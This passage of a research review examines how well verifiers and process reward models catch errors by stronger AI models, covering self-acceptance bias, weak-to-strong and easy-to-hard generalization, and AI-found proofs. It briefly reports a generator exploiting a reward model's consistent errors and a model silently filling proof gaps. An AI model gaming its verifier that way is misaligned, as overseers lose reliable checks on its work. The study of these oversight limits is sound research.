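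Another explanation is that the PRM scores steps on whether they look correct, while reasoning models often write tentative steps that they later abandon. Always keeping the continuation with the highest score could cut off useful exploration even if every score were accurate.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, describe an intervention that could help decide between these explanations. They use pairs of responses to isolate the effects of style on a reward model, then use sparse autoencoders to reduce those effects without retraining it. They warn that directly suppressing a network's activity makes the reward model worse, because its representations of different things are entangled. If a careful intervention of this kind made Qwen2.5-Math-PRM useful to reasoning models again, that would be good evidence that formatting had caused the problem.

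### Style, substance and larger gaps

None of these studies measures how much of a verifier's drop in accuracy on newer models comes from style and how much from new reasoning. A study could test this by rewriting a newer model's solutions in an older model's style, keeping every inference and mistake, and running the verifier on both versions. Suppose the verifier catches 80% of the older model's errors, 60% of the newer model's, and 75% of the newer model's after rewriting. Style would then account for 15 of the 20 percentage points lost, and the other 5 would reflect errors that are new or harder to spot.

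The distinction matters in practice because style is much easier to fix. When a new model comes out, developers can see its format at once and rewrite their old labelled solutions to match, keeping the labels. But new kinds of inference need new labels from someone able to judge the reasoning.

The evidence so far points to both causes. The break that Dontsov and colleagues found is tied more closely to the type of model than to its ability, which suggests that the main cause there is unfamiliar presentation or the way reasoning models explore. The refresh gain in the shelf-life study is harder to attribute. All nine of its generators are ordinary instruction-tuned models, and both answers in a pair share a generator's style, so differences in style should matter less. But fresh training could still have helped the judges read the newer models' answers without teaching them to recognize any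 new kind of error.

Extending these results to a much larger jump in ability is also risky. The shelf-life study covers one step, from an average accuracy of about 23% on DeepScaleR to about 46%. If every further step of that size removed another 4 points, the benefit of the original training would be gone after five or six steps. But one step can't show whether the losses add up this way. They could level off if most of the loss comes from a one-time change of style, or grow suddenly when a model starts to use inferences that the training data lacks.

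A better test would apply one fixed verifier to a long series of later models. The newest generator in the shelf-life study dates from March 2025, so researchers could already add many later releases. They would also need to include problems that none of the older models solved, and check the steps of the new solutions as well as the final answers.

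## How hard the errors of stronger models are to detect

A verifier can miss a stronger model's errors even when its training data is up to date, because the errors may be harder to detect. Researchers measure this by keeping the verifier fixed and changing the model that writes the solutions. Many of the verifiers in these experiments are general language models prompted to judge a solution. They weren't trained specifically on labelled steps from an older generator, so outdated step labels can't explain their mistakes.

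### One verifier, many generators

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters as both generators and verifiers. They took 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 verbal reasoning problems from 12 benchmarks. Each generator answered each problem 64 times. A verifier saw the problem and one solution, wrote an assessment and gave a verdict. The researchers scored the verdicts against known final answers, not against the steps.

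Zhou and colleagues calculated the true negative rate only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, to separate the effect of the generator from that of the problem. They drew one wrong solution per problem from each generator, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. In all three subjects, nearly every verifier got worse at catching errors as the generators improved. Two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict also got worse, but by less. The verifiers accepted most correct solutions from every generator, and a slightly larger share from the stronger ones.

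The drop from 68% to 17% probably overstates the effect of strength, because Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same model family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that verifiers are biased towards accepting wrong solutions from their own family. Faulty answer keys may also contribute. The filter drops many sound problems because strong models always solve them, but it keeps problems with wrong keys, where a verifier that accepts a correct solution is scored as wrong. However, faulty keys would have to affect a very large share of the remaining problems to account for the 51-point drop.

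Verifiers rejected more correct solutions as problems got harder, while their ability to catch errors showed no clear trend. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which goes wrong when they can't solve it. In 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections on hard problems, its own working contained a mistake. A successor that takes on harder problems could therefore lead verifiers to reject more correct solutions because the problems are harder, and to accept more incorrect ones because of how it writes.

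### Surface-level errors

Zhou and colleagues think stronger models' errors are harder to catch because fewer are visible on the surface. They had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for self-contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual mistakes, and missing final answers. The share of wrong solutions with such errors fell as the models generating them got stronger. In the solutions they read closely, strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

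Suppose the task is to find every real solution of *x*² = 4*x*. One model writes that *x* is 0 or 4 and later gives the answer as 5. A reader can reject this answer without doing any algebra because it contradicts the earlier step. Another model divides both sides by *x* and answers 4. Its steps are consistent and 4 is a solution, but dividing by *x* has lost the solution *x* = 0. To catch this error, the verifier has to notice that the division assumes *x* is not 0.

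*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) supports part of this explanation. Both people and models found missing premises harder to spot than contradictions or invented facts. But the models' detection rate for omissions rose from 31% with a generic prompt to 79% with one that listed the types of error. The false alarm rate on sound arguments was 20% with both prompts. The models could evidently recognise many omissions that they didn't look for without the list.

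Zhou and colleagues' analysis shows only that surface errors and detection decline together. A better test would exclude solutions with surface errors and compare detection rates on the rest. If verifiers caught weak and strong models' errors equally often, surface errors would explain the decline in detection. If a gap remained, another cause would be likely, such as strong models sharing more of the verifier's misconceptions.

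### Expert labels on frontier models' proofs

Final answers can't show whether a verifier finds the wrong step. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to 80 recent olympiad problems. They hired 52 annotators, most with graduate degrees, to judge all 1,860 steps. The annotators marked 780 steps as wrong. They were strict, counting a step as wrong if it lacked a needed justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

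The table shows how some of the 29 verifiers performed. The last column gives each one's score out of 100 for finding the first wrong step.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | First-error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 37.3 |
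| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 96.8% | 15.3% | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 2.5 |

Weak verifiers failed by marking nearly every step correct. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then used it as if it held for all inputs. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted the step.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best open PRM in the comparison, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), ProcessBench takes its problems from four collections, ranging from school word problems to olympiad problems. Both benchmarks score a verifier by the harmonic mean of two rates: how often it finds the first error in a flawed solution, and how often it passes a correct one. Because the formula is the same, the drop seems to show how much harder frontier models' errors are to find.

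However, the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. The problems in *Hard2Verify* are harder and newer, and 78.5% are open-ended, compared with about 10% in ProcessBench. The solutions are formal proofs, and the grading requires justification as well as truth. Separating these causes would require at least two more sets of solutions, one from older models on the new problems and one from newer models on the old ones.

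The PRM's score also seems to rest on few solutions. Its percentages fit a subset of 18 correct solutions and 82 flawed ones. If so, it passed 10 of the 18 correct solutions and flagged 64 of the 82 flawed ones, but identified the first wrong step in only 23 of those 64.

In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all attempted problems from the same pool, and each was tested on finding errors in the solutions. All three caught errors most easily in solutions by Sonnet, the weakest generator. But GPT-5 and Gemini did worst on Gemini's errors, even though GPT-5 produced more solutions that were fully correct than Gemini did. A stronger model's errors are therefore not always harder to detect.

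### Later verifiers

Newer models have done much better on *Hard2Verify*. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, GPT-5.4 mini flagged about 90% of the wrong steps at least once in eight runs, though counting a step as wrong after a single flag also adds false alarms. On research papers with errors that their authors had later corrected, the same model still missed about 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

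The paper also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written research proofs containing 24 errors that referees had identified. A single run found 54% of the errors, and further runs added almost nothing. Splitting each proof into self-contained pieces raised the figure to 66% for one run and 71% for several. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) concludes that checking is hardest in new areas of mathematics that a model doesn't know.

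Progress on *Hard2Verify* therefore doesn't settle whether current models can detect a successor's errors. GPT-5.4 mini scored 90%, but it is newer than the models that wrote those proofs. Process supervision for future models needs older verifiers to catch newer generators' errors.

### Accepting one's own errors

Developers often build a verifier from the same model as the generator, which creates a further problem. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that answer questions about medical images. When the models judged their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. To find out whether the models were lenient in general, the researchers had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written each one. They then adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were.

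All six still accepted their own errors more readily, with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5. If a verifier accepts half of the other models' errors, a ratio of 2.3 means it accepts about 70% of its own, and a ratio of 8.5 means about 89%.

Shared blind spots probably explain much of this. When the models answered the question again without seeing their first answer, they repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. In a five-round loop of checking and revising, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong and accepted. These models are small and judged short answers, not chains of reasoning. False acceptance was also 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones, so the 71% figure shouldn't be applied to mathematics.

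*When Does Verification Pay Off?* suggests that the problem is not limited to models checking their own work. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's. If strong models' errors are becoming more alike, as Goel and colleagues found, using a verifier from another developer may help less over time.

Repeating a check doesn't catch the errors that a verifier misses every time. Suppose a verifier always accepts 20% of a generator's wrong solutions and has an even chance of accepting each of the others. After five independent checks, 22.5% of the wrong solutions still pass every time, and no number of checks can bring this share below 20%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives general limits of this kind and recommends measuring a verifier on the errors of the generator it will actually check rather than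 on planted errors.

### Why false acceptances usually cost more

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, explain why this matters for picking the best of many solutions. Let *p* be the share of a generator's solutions that are correct and α the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts every correct solution and gives only pass or fail verdicts, then as the number of samples grows, the chance that the chosen solution is correct approaches

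*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)α).

More sampling can't raise this limit, because it adds accepted wrong solutions as fast as correct ones. If the verifier's only errors are false rejections, no wrong solution passes, and a large enough sample will contain a correct one that does, so the errors only make the search take longer.

This clean division disappears when a verifier makes both mistakes. If it also rejects a share β of the correct solutions, then

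share of accepted solutions that are wrong = (1 − *p*)α / (*p*(1 − β) + (1 − *p*)α).

The table applies this formula to 1,000 solutions, using the true negative rates of 68% and 17% from Zhou and colleagues. The other numbers are hypothetical. The verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions, the weaker generator is right 40% of the time, and the stronger one is right 70% of the time on the same problems.

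| Case | True negative rate | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker generator | 68% | 360 | 192 | 35% |
| Stronger generator, if detection stayed the same | 68% | 630 | 96 | 13% |
| Stronger generator, with worse detection | 17% | 630 | 249 | 28% |
| Stronger generator on harder problems | 17% | 360 | 498 | 58% |

Verification cuts the share of wrong solutions from 60% to 35% for the weaker generator, but only from 30% to 28% for the stronger one. The stronger generator's accepted solutions are still somewhat more reliable, because it makes fewer mistakes. That advantage disappears in the last row, where people give the stronger model problems it gets right only 40% of the time, and most of the solutions the verifier accepts are wrong.

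False rejections also increase the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. If the verifier rejected half of the weaker generator's correct solutions instead of a tenth, 200 correct and 192 wrong solutions would pass, and the wrong share would rise from 35% to 49%.

Agrawal and colleagues trace some false acceptances to the training data. Correct steps far outnumber wrong ones in PRM800K, so a PRM trained on it tends to accept uncertain steps. Their method, PRISM, trains the PRM to score a correct step above an incorrect one at the same point in a solution. On PRMBench, a test made by inserting errors into correct solutions, training this way and adding some examples cut a 7-billion-parameter PRM's false acceptance rate from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised its false rejection rate from 4.3% to 12.7%.

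The extra examples could be a drawback with stronger models. PRISM creates them by taking a later step from a solution and labeling it wrong at an earlier point because it appears too soon, even if the statement is true. A stronger model that compresses several steps into one might write such a line. PRMBench doesn't measure whether PRISM makes a PRM more likely to reject these valid shortcuts.

False acceptances may also matter less in reinforcement learning than this analysis suggests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that post-training is robust to wrong rewards, although the trained model collapsed in some of its runs. Random errors may largely average out over many attempts, but a generator can learn to exploit a consistent error. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which rephrasing a model's answers removed 43% of the reward it had gained by training against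 a PRM.

### When more examples would not help

If a verifier doesn't notice that a proof has lost the solution *x* = 0 because it can't tell when division is allowed, training it on more labelled proofs from a successor model may not help much. It needs more mathematical ability, more time to think or a smaller question. The three-premise argument would then be wrong about the cause. The verifier would still get less reliable as generators improved, but training it on a perfect sample of future errors wouldn't prevent this, and old step labels might remain useful if developers used them to train a stronger base model.

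Some evidence supports this. The general models in Zhou and colleagues' study got worse even though they hadn't been trained on any particular generator's labelled mistakes. On *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 far outperformed PRMs trained specifically to judge steps. Letting gpt-oss-120B reason for longer raised its step-level score from 61.5 to 74.6, while taking a majority vote over many quick judgments barely improved the score of the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

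A verifier's ability may also have to pass a threshold before it helps. In Zhou and colleagues' study, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the verifier brought little benefit when the generators were strong, and neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points. Below such a threshold, verification can favor the less accurate answers. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a stronger model's answers to very hard questions, and the answers the procedure marked as trustworthy were 7.1 points less accurate than the others. Haiku could challenge only what it partly understood, and it accepted what it did not understand.

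Pandit and colleagues are more hopeful, because the three frontier models usually judged more of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. But that is a low standard, because a verifier that accepted every step without checking it would be right exactly as often as the generator.

Other results show that ability isn't the only obstacle. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, had an AI agent search for prompts that would help gpt-oss-120B find the errors in 140 flawed olympiad proofs. The model caught 137 of them using twelve prompts together and 108 using the best single prompt. One useful prompt told the model to repair the proof and reject it if it needed repairs, because the model had been silently filling gaps it should have reported. But the researchers tuned the prompts on these same proofs, and some prompts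 led the model to reject many correct proofs. A more balanced combination of prompts raised smaller models' accuracy on three sets of proofs by up to 9.1 percentage points.

Training on the right examples can also make up for much of a verifier's lack of ability. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 at judging 94 advanced proofs, while a 35-billion-parameter model trained with expert labels scored 79.1, or 82.1 when it accepted only proofs that passed all eight checks. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) used verifiers to weight the votes among sampled answers to hard problems. Accuracy was 53.4% with a trained 7-billion-parameter verifier, 47.3% with an untrained 32-billion-parameter one, and 42.9% with a plain majority vote. Both trained verifiers learned from material close to their tests, which developers don't have for a stronger model that doesn't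 exist yet.

An experiment could separate the two obstacles by training a verifier on labelled errors from a strong generator and measuring how much of its lost true negative rate it recovers. Fresh data recovered only about four points in Singh and colleagues' work, but the gap between their generators was modest. If most of the loss remained, the obvious remedy would be to build the verifier from the successor itself, which can follow its own reasoning, but that verifier would also be the most likely to accept the successor's errors.

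## Training on easy problems or weak labels and testing on hard ones

If a verifier's ability matters as much as the age of its examples, developers could keep their old labels and train a stronger model on them. Two kinds of experiment test parts of this idea. Experiments on easy-to-hard generalization train a model on easy problems with accurate labels and test whether it can handle harder ones. Experiments on weak-to-strong generalization train a strong model on a weaker model's less accurate labels and test whether it outperforms the weaker model, usually on the same kind of problem. Neither kind normally tests the verifier on a newer generator's reasoning.

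### Accurate labels on easier problems

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* treats MATH problems at official difficulty levels 1 to 3 as easy and those at levels 4 and 5 as hard. The researchers trained generators to imitate solutions to easy problems and trained verifiers on labels for easy problems, mainly from PRM800K. Both started from Llemma, an open mathematics model with 7 or 34 billion parameters.

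They hypothesize that the ability to judge solutions carries over to harder problems better than the ability to produce them. Solving *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6 = 0 requires a model to find a first root, perhaps by trial and error, but a verifier checking a solution that starts from *x* = 1 only has to substitute: 1 − 6 + 11 − 6 = 0. A verifier that learned substitution from quadratic equations can do this even if it would never have found the root. The argument is strongest when harder solutions are new arrangements of familiar steps, though longer solutions still give the verifier more chances to reject a correct step. A verifier that independently rejects each correct step with 5% probability passes 77% of correct five-step solutions but only 36% of correct twenty-step ones.

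The results supported the hypothesis when verifiers weighted the votes among sampled solutions. Weighted voting with verifiers trained on easy problems beat a plain majority vote, and by a larger margin on hard problems than on easy ones. The best system reached 52.5% on MATH500 with 1,024 solutions per problem. The best plain majority vote reported for a generator trained on easy problems was 46.0%, though with only 256 solutions.

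A 7-billion-parameter verifier also improved the results of a 34-billion-parameter generator, which is mildly encouraging for supervising stronger models. But the generator was trained to imitate the same kind of solutions that the verifier was trained to judge. This probably avoided the mismatch that Snell and colleagues suspected had made PRM800K's labels fail on PaLM 2.

Reinforcement learning gave weaker support. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter generator's accuracy (%) on MATH500 after different kinds of training. MetaMath is a set of ChatGPT solutions, which the researchers paired with automatic step labels.

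| Training | PRM800K, easy | PRM800K, hard | MetaMath, easy | MetaMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of easy solutions only | 28.2 | 12.2 | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| Then reinforcement on easy problems, using their answers | 42.0 | 14.1 | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| Then reinforcement on all problems, using easy answers and the PRM | 45.4 | 14.9 | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| Then reinforcement on all problems, using all answers | 42.0 | 10.7 | 50.8 | 13.4 |

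Most of the improvement was on easy problems. The percentages imply that 262 of the 500 test problems are hard, so with the PRM and the hard questions added, the model solved only two more hard problems with each dataset (39 instead of 37, and 42 instead of 40). With direct preference optimisation on MetaMath, adding hard questions scored by the PRM lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%.

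The paper emphasises that generators trained with the PRM beat generators that also had the answers to hard problems. But the extra answers made the latter worse at hard problems, so they were easy to beat. The researchers also chose the best version of each generator by its accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels, so some answers to hard problems influenced the result.

It is also unclear whether the ability to judge solutions carried over from easy problems to hard ones better than the ability to solve problems did. A generator trained to imitate only easy PRM800K solutions solved 12.2% of the hard problems, compared with 13.0% for one trained only on hard solutions and 9.9% for one trained on both. The researchers suspect that the generators learned little more than a format from these solutions.

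Step labels weren't essential either, since outcome reward models trained on easy problems performed about as well as PRMs. Their outputs agreed more with the PRMs' outputs than with the final-answer labels they were trained to predict. An outcome verifier trained on introductory programming problems also helped on harder ones. Using it to choose the best of 16 programs from a 34-billion-parameter generator raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 6.0% to 10.7%, but the number of competition problems solved rose only from 1 to 3 out of 100.

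### Larger gaps in difficulty

Levels 3 and 4 of MATH are neighbours, whereas developers may want to go from competition problems to research. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested wider gaps. They estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of existing models. In their formula, a model of ability θ solves a question of difficulty β with probability

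1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − β)).

It therefore succeeds half the time when θ and β are equal, and 88% of the time when θ exceeds β by 2. They sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. They then fine-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time and tested them on the other groups.

The gains were largest on neighbouring groups and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. A Qwen model trained on the easiest MMLU-Pro questions improved on nearby groups but did badly on the harder half. When the gap was wide, training sometimes made models worse.

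Kordi and colleagues present this as a direct challenge to the more optimistic studies. However, they trained solvers, not verifiers, so judging solutions may still transfer better than solving problems. The training sets were also small, with about 132 of the 1,324 MATH problems in each group. Each model trained on its group for five epochs, which could harm a model that was already instruction-tuned.

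They also object that earlier studies used human ratings of difficulty, which often correlate poorly with what models find hard. This seems less of a problem for the MATH levels, since Llemma solved 28.2% of the easy problems and only 12.2% of the hard ones after imitation training. The more serious objection is that comparing two broad groups of neighbouring levels reveals little about a large jump in difficulty. Someone could test such a jump by training PRMs on one difficulty group at a time and measuring how many wrong steps they reject and how many correct steps they accept in each of the other groups.

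*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) provides better evidence about verifiers. Its verifier, ThinkPRM, writes out its reasoning about each step before giving a verdict. Trained on about 8,000 step labels, or 1% of PRM800K, it beat conventional PRMs trained on the full set by 8% on a subset of GPQA's science questions and by 4.5% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. On mathematics benchmarks, it also outperformed the same base model prompted to act as a judge.

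So a small number of old mathematics labels can bring out judgment that a capable model already has, even in other subjects. The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the base model's knowledge and how much from reasoning before each verdict.

### Weak labels and a stronger student

Burns and colleagues introduced the standard weak-to-strong experiment, which uses three models. A small model, the teacher, learns from correct labels and then labels new examples. A large model, the student, learns from the teacher's labels. Another copy of the large model learns from correct labels and serves as the ceiling. They measure success by performance gap recovered (PGR):

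PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so PGR is 60%. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0%.

The models came from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered was only about 25%, but it rose to nearly 80% when training also encouraged the student to be confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. EleutherAI, a research group, later tried several modifications and found possible signs of consistent improvement only from a similar confidence term.

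On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. Passing the labels through models of intermediate size also helped. Results were worst for predicting which ChatGPT responses people would prefer. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, and intermediate models didn't help. Of the three tasks, this is the closest to training a verifier because it produces a reward model, although that model learns people's preferences rather than whether steps are valid.

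### When a student avoids its teacher's errors

A student model that copied its teacher's labels perfectly would copy the errors too. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows that the student can do better than its teacher if it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. The main condition is that wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, and that the student usually gives neighbouring examples the same label.

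Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 steps and gets 80% right. The steps form 100 groups of ten, and the steps in each group are either all valid or all invalid. The student can't tell the steps in a group apart, so it gives them all the majority label. If the teacher makes two errors in every group, the student follows the eight correct labels and gets all 1,000 steps right. If the teacher's errors instead fill 20 whole groups, the student copies all 200 errors. With a ceiling of 100%, PGR is 100% in the first case and 0% in the second, even though the teacher is equally accurate in both.

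Labels based on completions can contain consistent, harmful errors, because a labelling model that can't carry out a method will mark every step of it as wrong. People may also make consistent mistakes, and Burns and colleagues warn that future models might copy human errors more easily than today's student models copy the errors of small models.

Lang and colleagues also consider examples that the teacher hasn't labelled at all, which is closer to the problem of new reasoning. A student can label these correctly if they have enough correctly labelled neighbours. What counts as a neighbour depends on how the student represents the examples, so a stronger model might recognise that two inferences are alike when a weaker one would not. But the theory doesn't cover inferences that have no correctly labelled neighbours.

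Another line of theory measures how often the student disagrees with its teacher, which researchers call the misfit. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) derives the rule that the gain in accuracy is roughly equal to the misfit. In the example, the student that rejects 20% of the labels gains 20 points, and the one that accepts every label gains nothing. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove a version with fewer assumptions:

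student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + ε.

The term ε matters because a student can also disagree with labels that are right. In one regression example, ε vanishes as the student gets larger. This supports using stronger students, though a language model may not behave like a regression.

Training on more weak labels can make the student worse. Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy on the preference task often peaked and then fell during the first pass through the data. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive a similar pattern for linear regression, where the student learns too little from too few labels and can inherit the teacher's errors from too many. In another setting they study, extra labels do no harm, but the student has to exceed a certain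 size to beat its teacher.

Unlabelled data doesn't always show whether a student will benefit from a teacher's labels. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two cases with identical teachers' labels but different correct answers. One teacher improves the student's accuracy in the first case and reduces it in the second. A modest number of correct labels can show which case applies. Developers using process supervision would therefore still need experts to check some of a new model's steps, even if they hoped to rely mainly on weaker labellers.

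### Weak labels on unfamiliar data

A change in the data can affect the teacher as well as the student. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), teachers labelled examples unlike their own training data, much as current labellers would have to do with a new model's solutions. Students trained on these labels rarely used their abilities as fully as they did without the change.

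In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) switched datasets only for testing. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on preference labels from models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, then tested them on other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The datasets differ in their questions, labelling rules, and response styles and sources, which makes the test broader than most weak-to-strong experiments but leaves the cause of any failure unclear.

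The results are better than the paper's title suggests. With ordinary weak-to-strong training, students beat their teachers in 22 of 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets. Their average lead was 2.4 points on unfamiliar data, which was unfamiliar to the teachers too, and 1.2 points on familiar data. The students fell short of the ceiling by 6.4 points on unfamiliar data and 1.0 point on familiar data.

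Weak labels accounted for only 1.15 of those 6.4 points, which implies that a model trained on correct labels from the original dataset would still have fallen 5.2 points short. Most of the loss therefore came from what the examples covered, not from mistakes in their labels. This is a problem for anyone relying on old examples, even accurately labeled ones.

Le and colleagues reduced the total shortfall to 5.45 points with ANCHOR, a method that discourages the student's internal representations from drifting during fine-tuning. ANCHOR nearly eliminated the extra loss from weak labels, presumably because it preserved useful knowledge from pretraining.

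The results also show that PGR can be misleading when the teacher is almost as good as the ceiling. In one case the ceiling was only 0.26 points above the teacher, so a gain of 2.75 points over the teacher produced a PGR of more than 1,000%.

### Weak step labels in biology

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) applied weak-to-strong ideas to a PRM for questions about whether suppressing one gene changes the activity of another, and in which direction. Expert step labels are scarce in this field, so Qwen3-4B wrote 351,000 solutions and other models labelled the steps. One model judged each step under three prompts, several smaller models tried to finish the solution from each step, and a majority vote decided the label.

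The researchers then measured whether the labellers agreed about each step and about steps with similar meanings, and used these measures to select a balanced set of 100,000 solutions. On a cell type missing from the training data, choosing the best of eight solutions gave an average F1 score of about 64.5% with the selected set and 64.0% with the full one. A majority vote scored 55.6% and PRMs trained on PRM800K scored about 57.5%, so step labels from mathematics helped only slightly in biology.

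Chan and colleagues also used their PRM to choose among solutions from a different generator, the biological reasoning model rbio1. This raised the average from 56.6% for a single attempt to 70.6%. The full training set did better than the selected ones here, and nearly all of the gain was in predicting the direction of change.

The labels were strong in one respect, because the judge had 32 billion parameters and could see the correct final answer, while the PRM had only 4 billion. The study also scores only final answers. Because the PRM treats the final answer as the last step, it may have learned which answers are likely without learning to judge the biology behind them.

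### Old labels in stronger verifiers

Fair evidence suggests that a stronger verifier could extend old examples to new reasoning if that reasoning applies familiar kinds of inference to harder problems or another subject. ThinkPRM is the best evidence because it needed so few labels. The evidence is much weaker for unfamiliar kinds of inference. Le and colleagues' reward models lost several points even when moved between datasets concerned with the same quality, and correct labels would not have restored those points.

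Earlier training might still reduce the number of new labels a verifier needs. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) trained models to plan tasks written as graphs or code, but the skill didn't reliably carry over to the same tasks in ordinary language. However, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained first on graphs and then on language scored 78.2% on the language version, compared with 69.8% after the same number of training steps on language alone. Verifiers may not benefit in the same way, because these models were solvers and updating an old judge worked poorly in the shelf-life study.

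A direct test would be to train verifiers from increasingly strong base models on PRM800K alone, then test them on the expert-labelled proofs in *Hard2Verify*. For comparison, each base model would also need a version trained without step labels and one trained on fresh labels from recent proofs. If fresh labels beat old ones by 15 points with an older base model but by only 3 with a newer one, greater ability would seem to make up for most of what the old examples lack.

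However, if the newer model did just as well without any step labels, the old labels would not explain its performance. A newer base model's pretraining data may also include recent models' reasoning, so it could have learned about new errors from that data rather than by generalizing from the old examples.

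## AI-discovered mathematics as a test of unfamiliar reasoning

The experiments described so far score verifiers against known answers. In 2026, AI models settled several open mathematical questions, which is closer to what developers expect from a stronger model. The evidence on these discoveries comes from case reports, none of which tested a process reward model trained on older solutions. But the reports show how new the reasoning looked to experts and why people could trust the results.

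### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs because it repeats certain distances many times. Since 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4², a point well inside a grid has 12 others at distance 5, and shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns that distance into 1. By choosing the distance carefully, Erdős got about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, for some constant *c*. The exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

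An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. Alon, Bloom and colleagues give a simplified version of the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. In their version, the exponent stays above 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and any fixed amount above 1, however small, is enough to disprove the conjecture.

The grid points can be read as complex numbers *a* + *bi*, with *a* and *b* whole. These belong to a number field, a number system made by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions. The field's degree is its number of dimensions. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose another field and use more and more primes. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the remarks, shows that this only gives Erdős's bound again, with no hint that changing the field would help. The model instead kept the primes fixed and used an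 infinite sequence of fields of increasing degree. Each field gives a grid in many dimensions, which the proof projects onto the plane.

Most of the ingredients for the proof already existed. Mathematicians had known since the 1960s how to build suitable sequences of fields, and another key step resembles an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from fields of bounded degree, and he thought of letting the degree increase, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Arul Shankar considers the proof extremely ingenious but very "human". Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. They had no particular reason to look, since most people believed the conjecture.

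So the plan was new, but most of its steps were familiar to number theorists. A verifier with enough knowledge of number theory could in principle have checked each step without having seen the strategy before.

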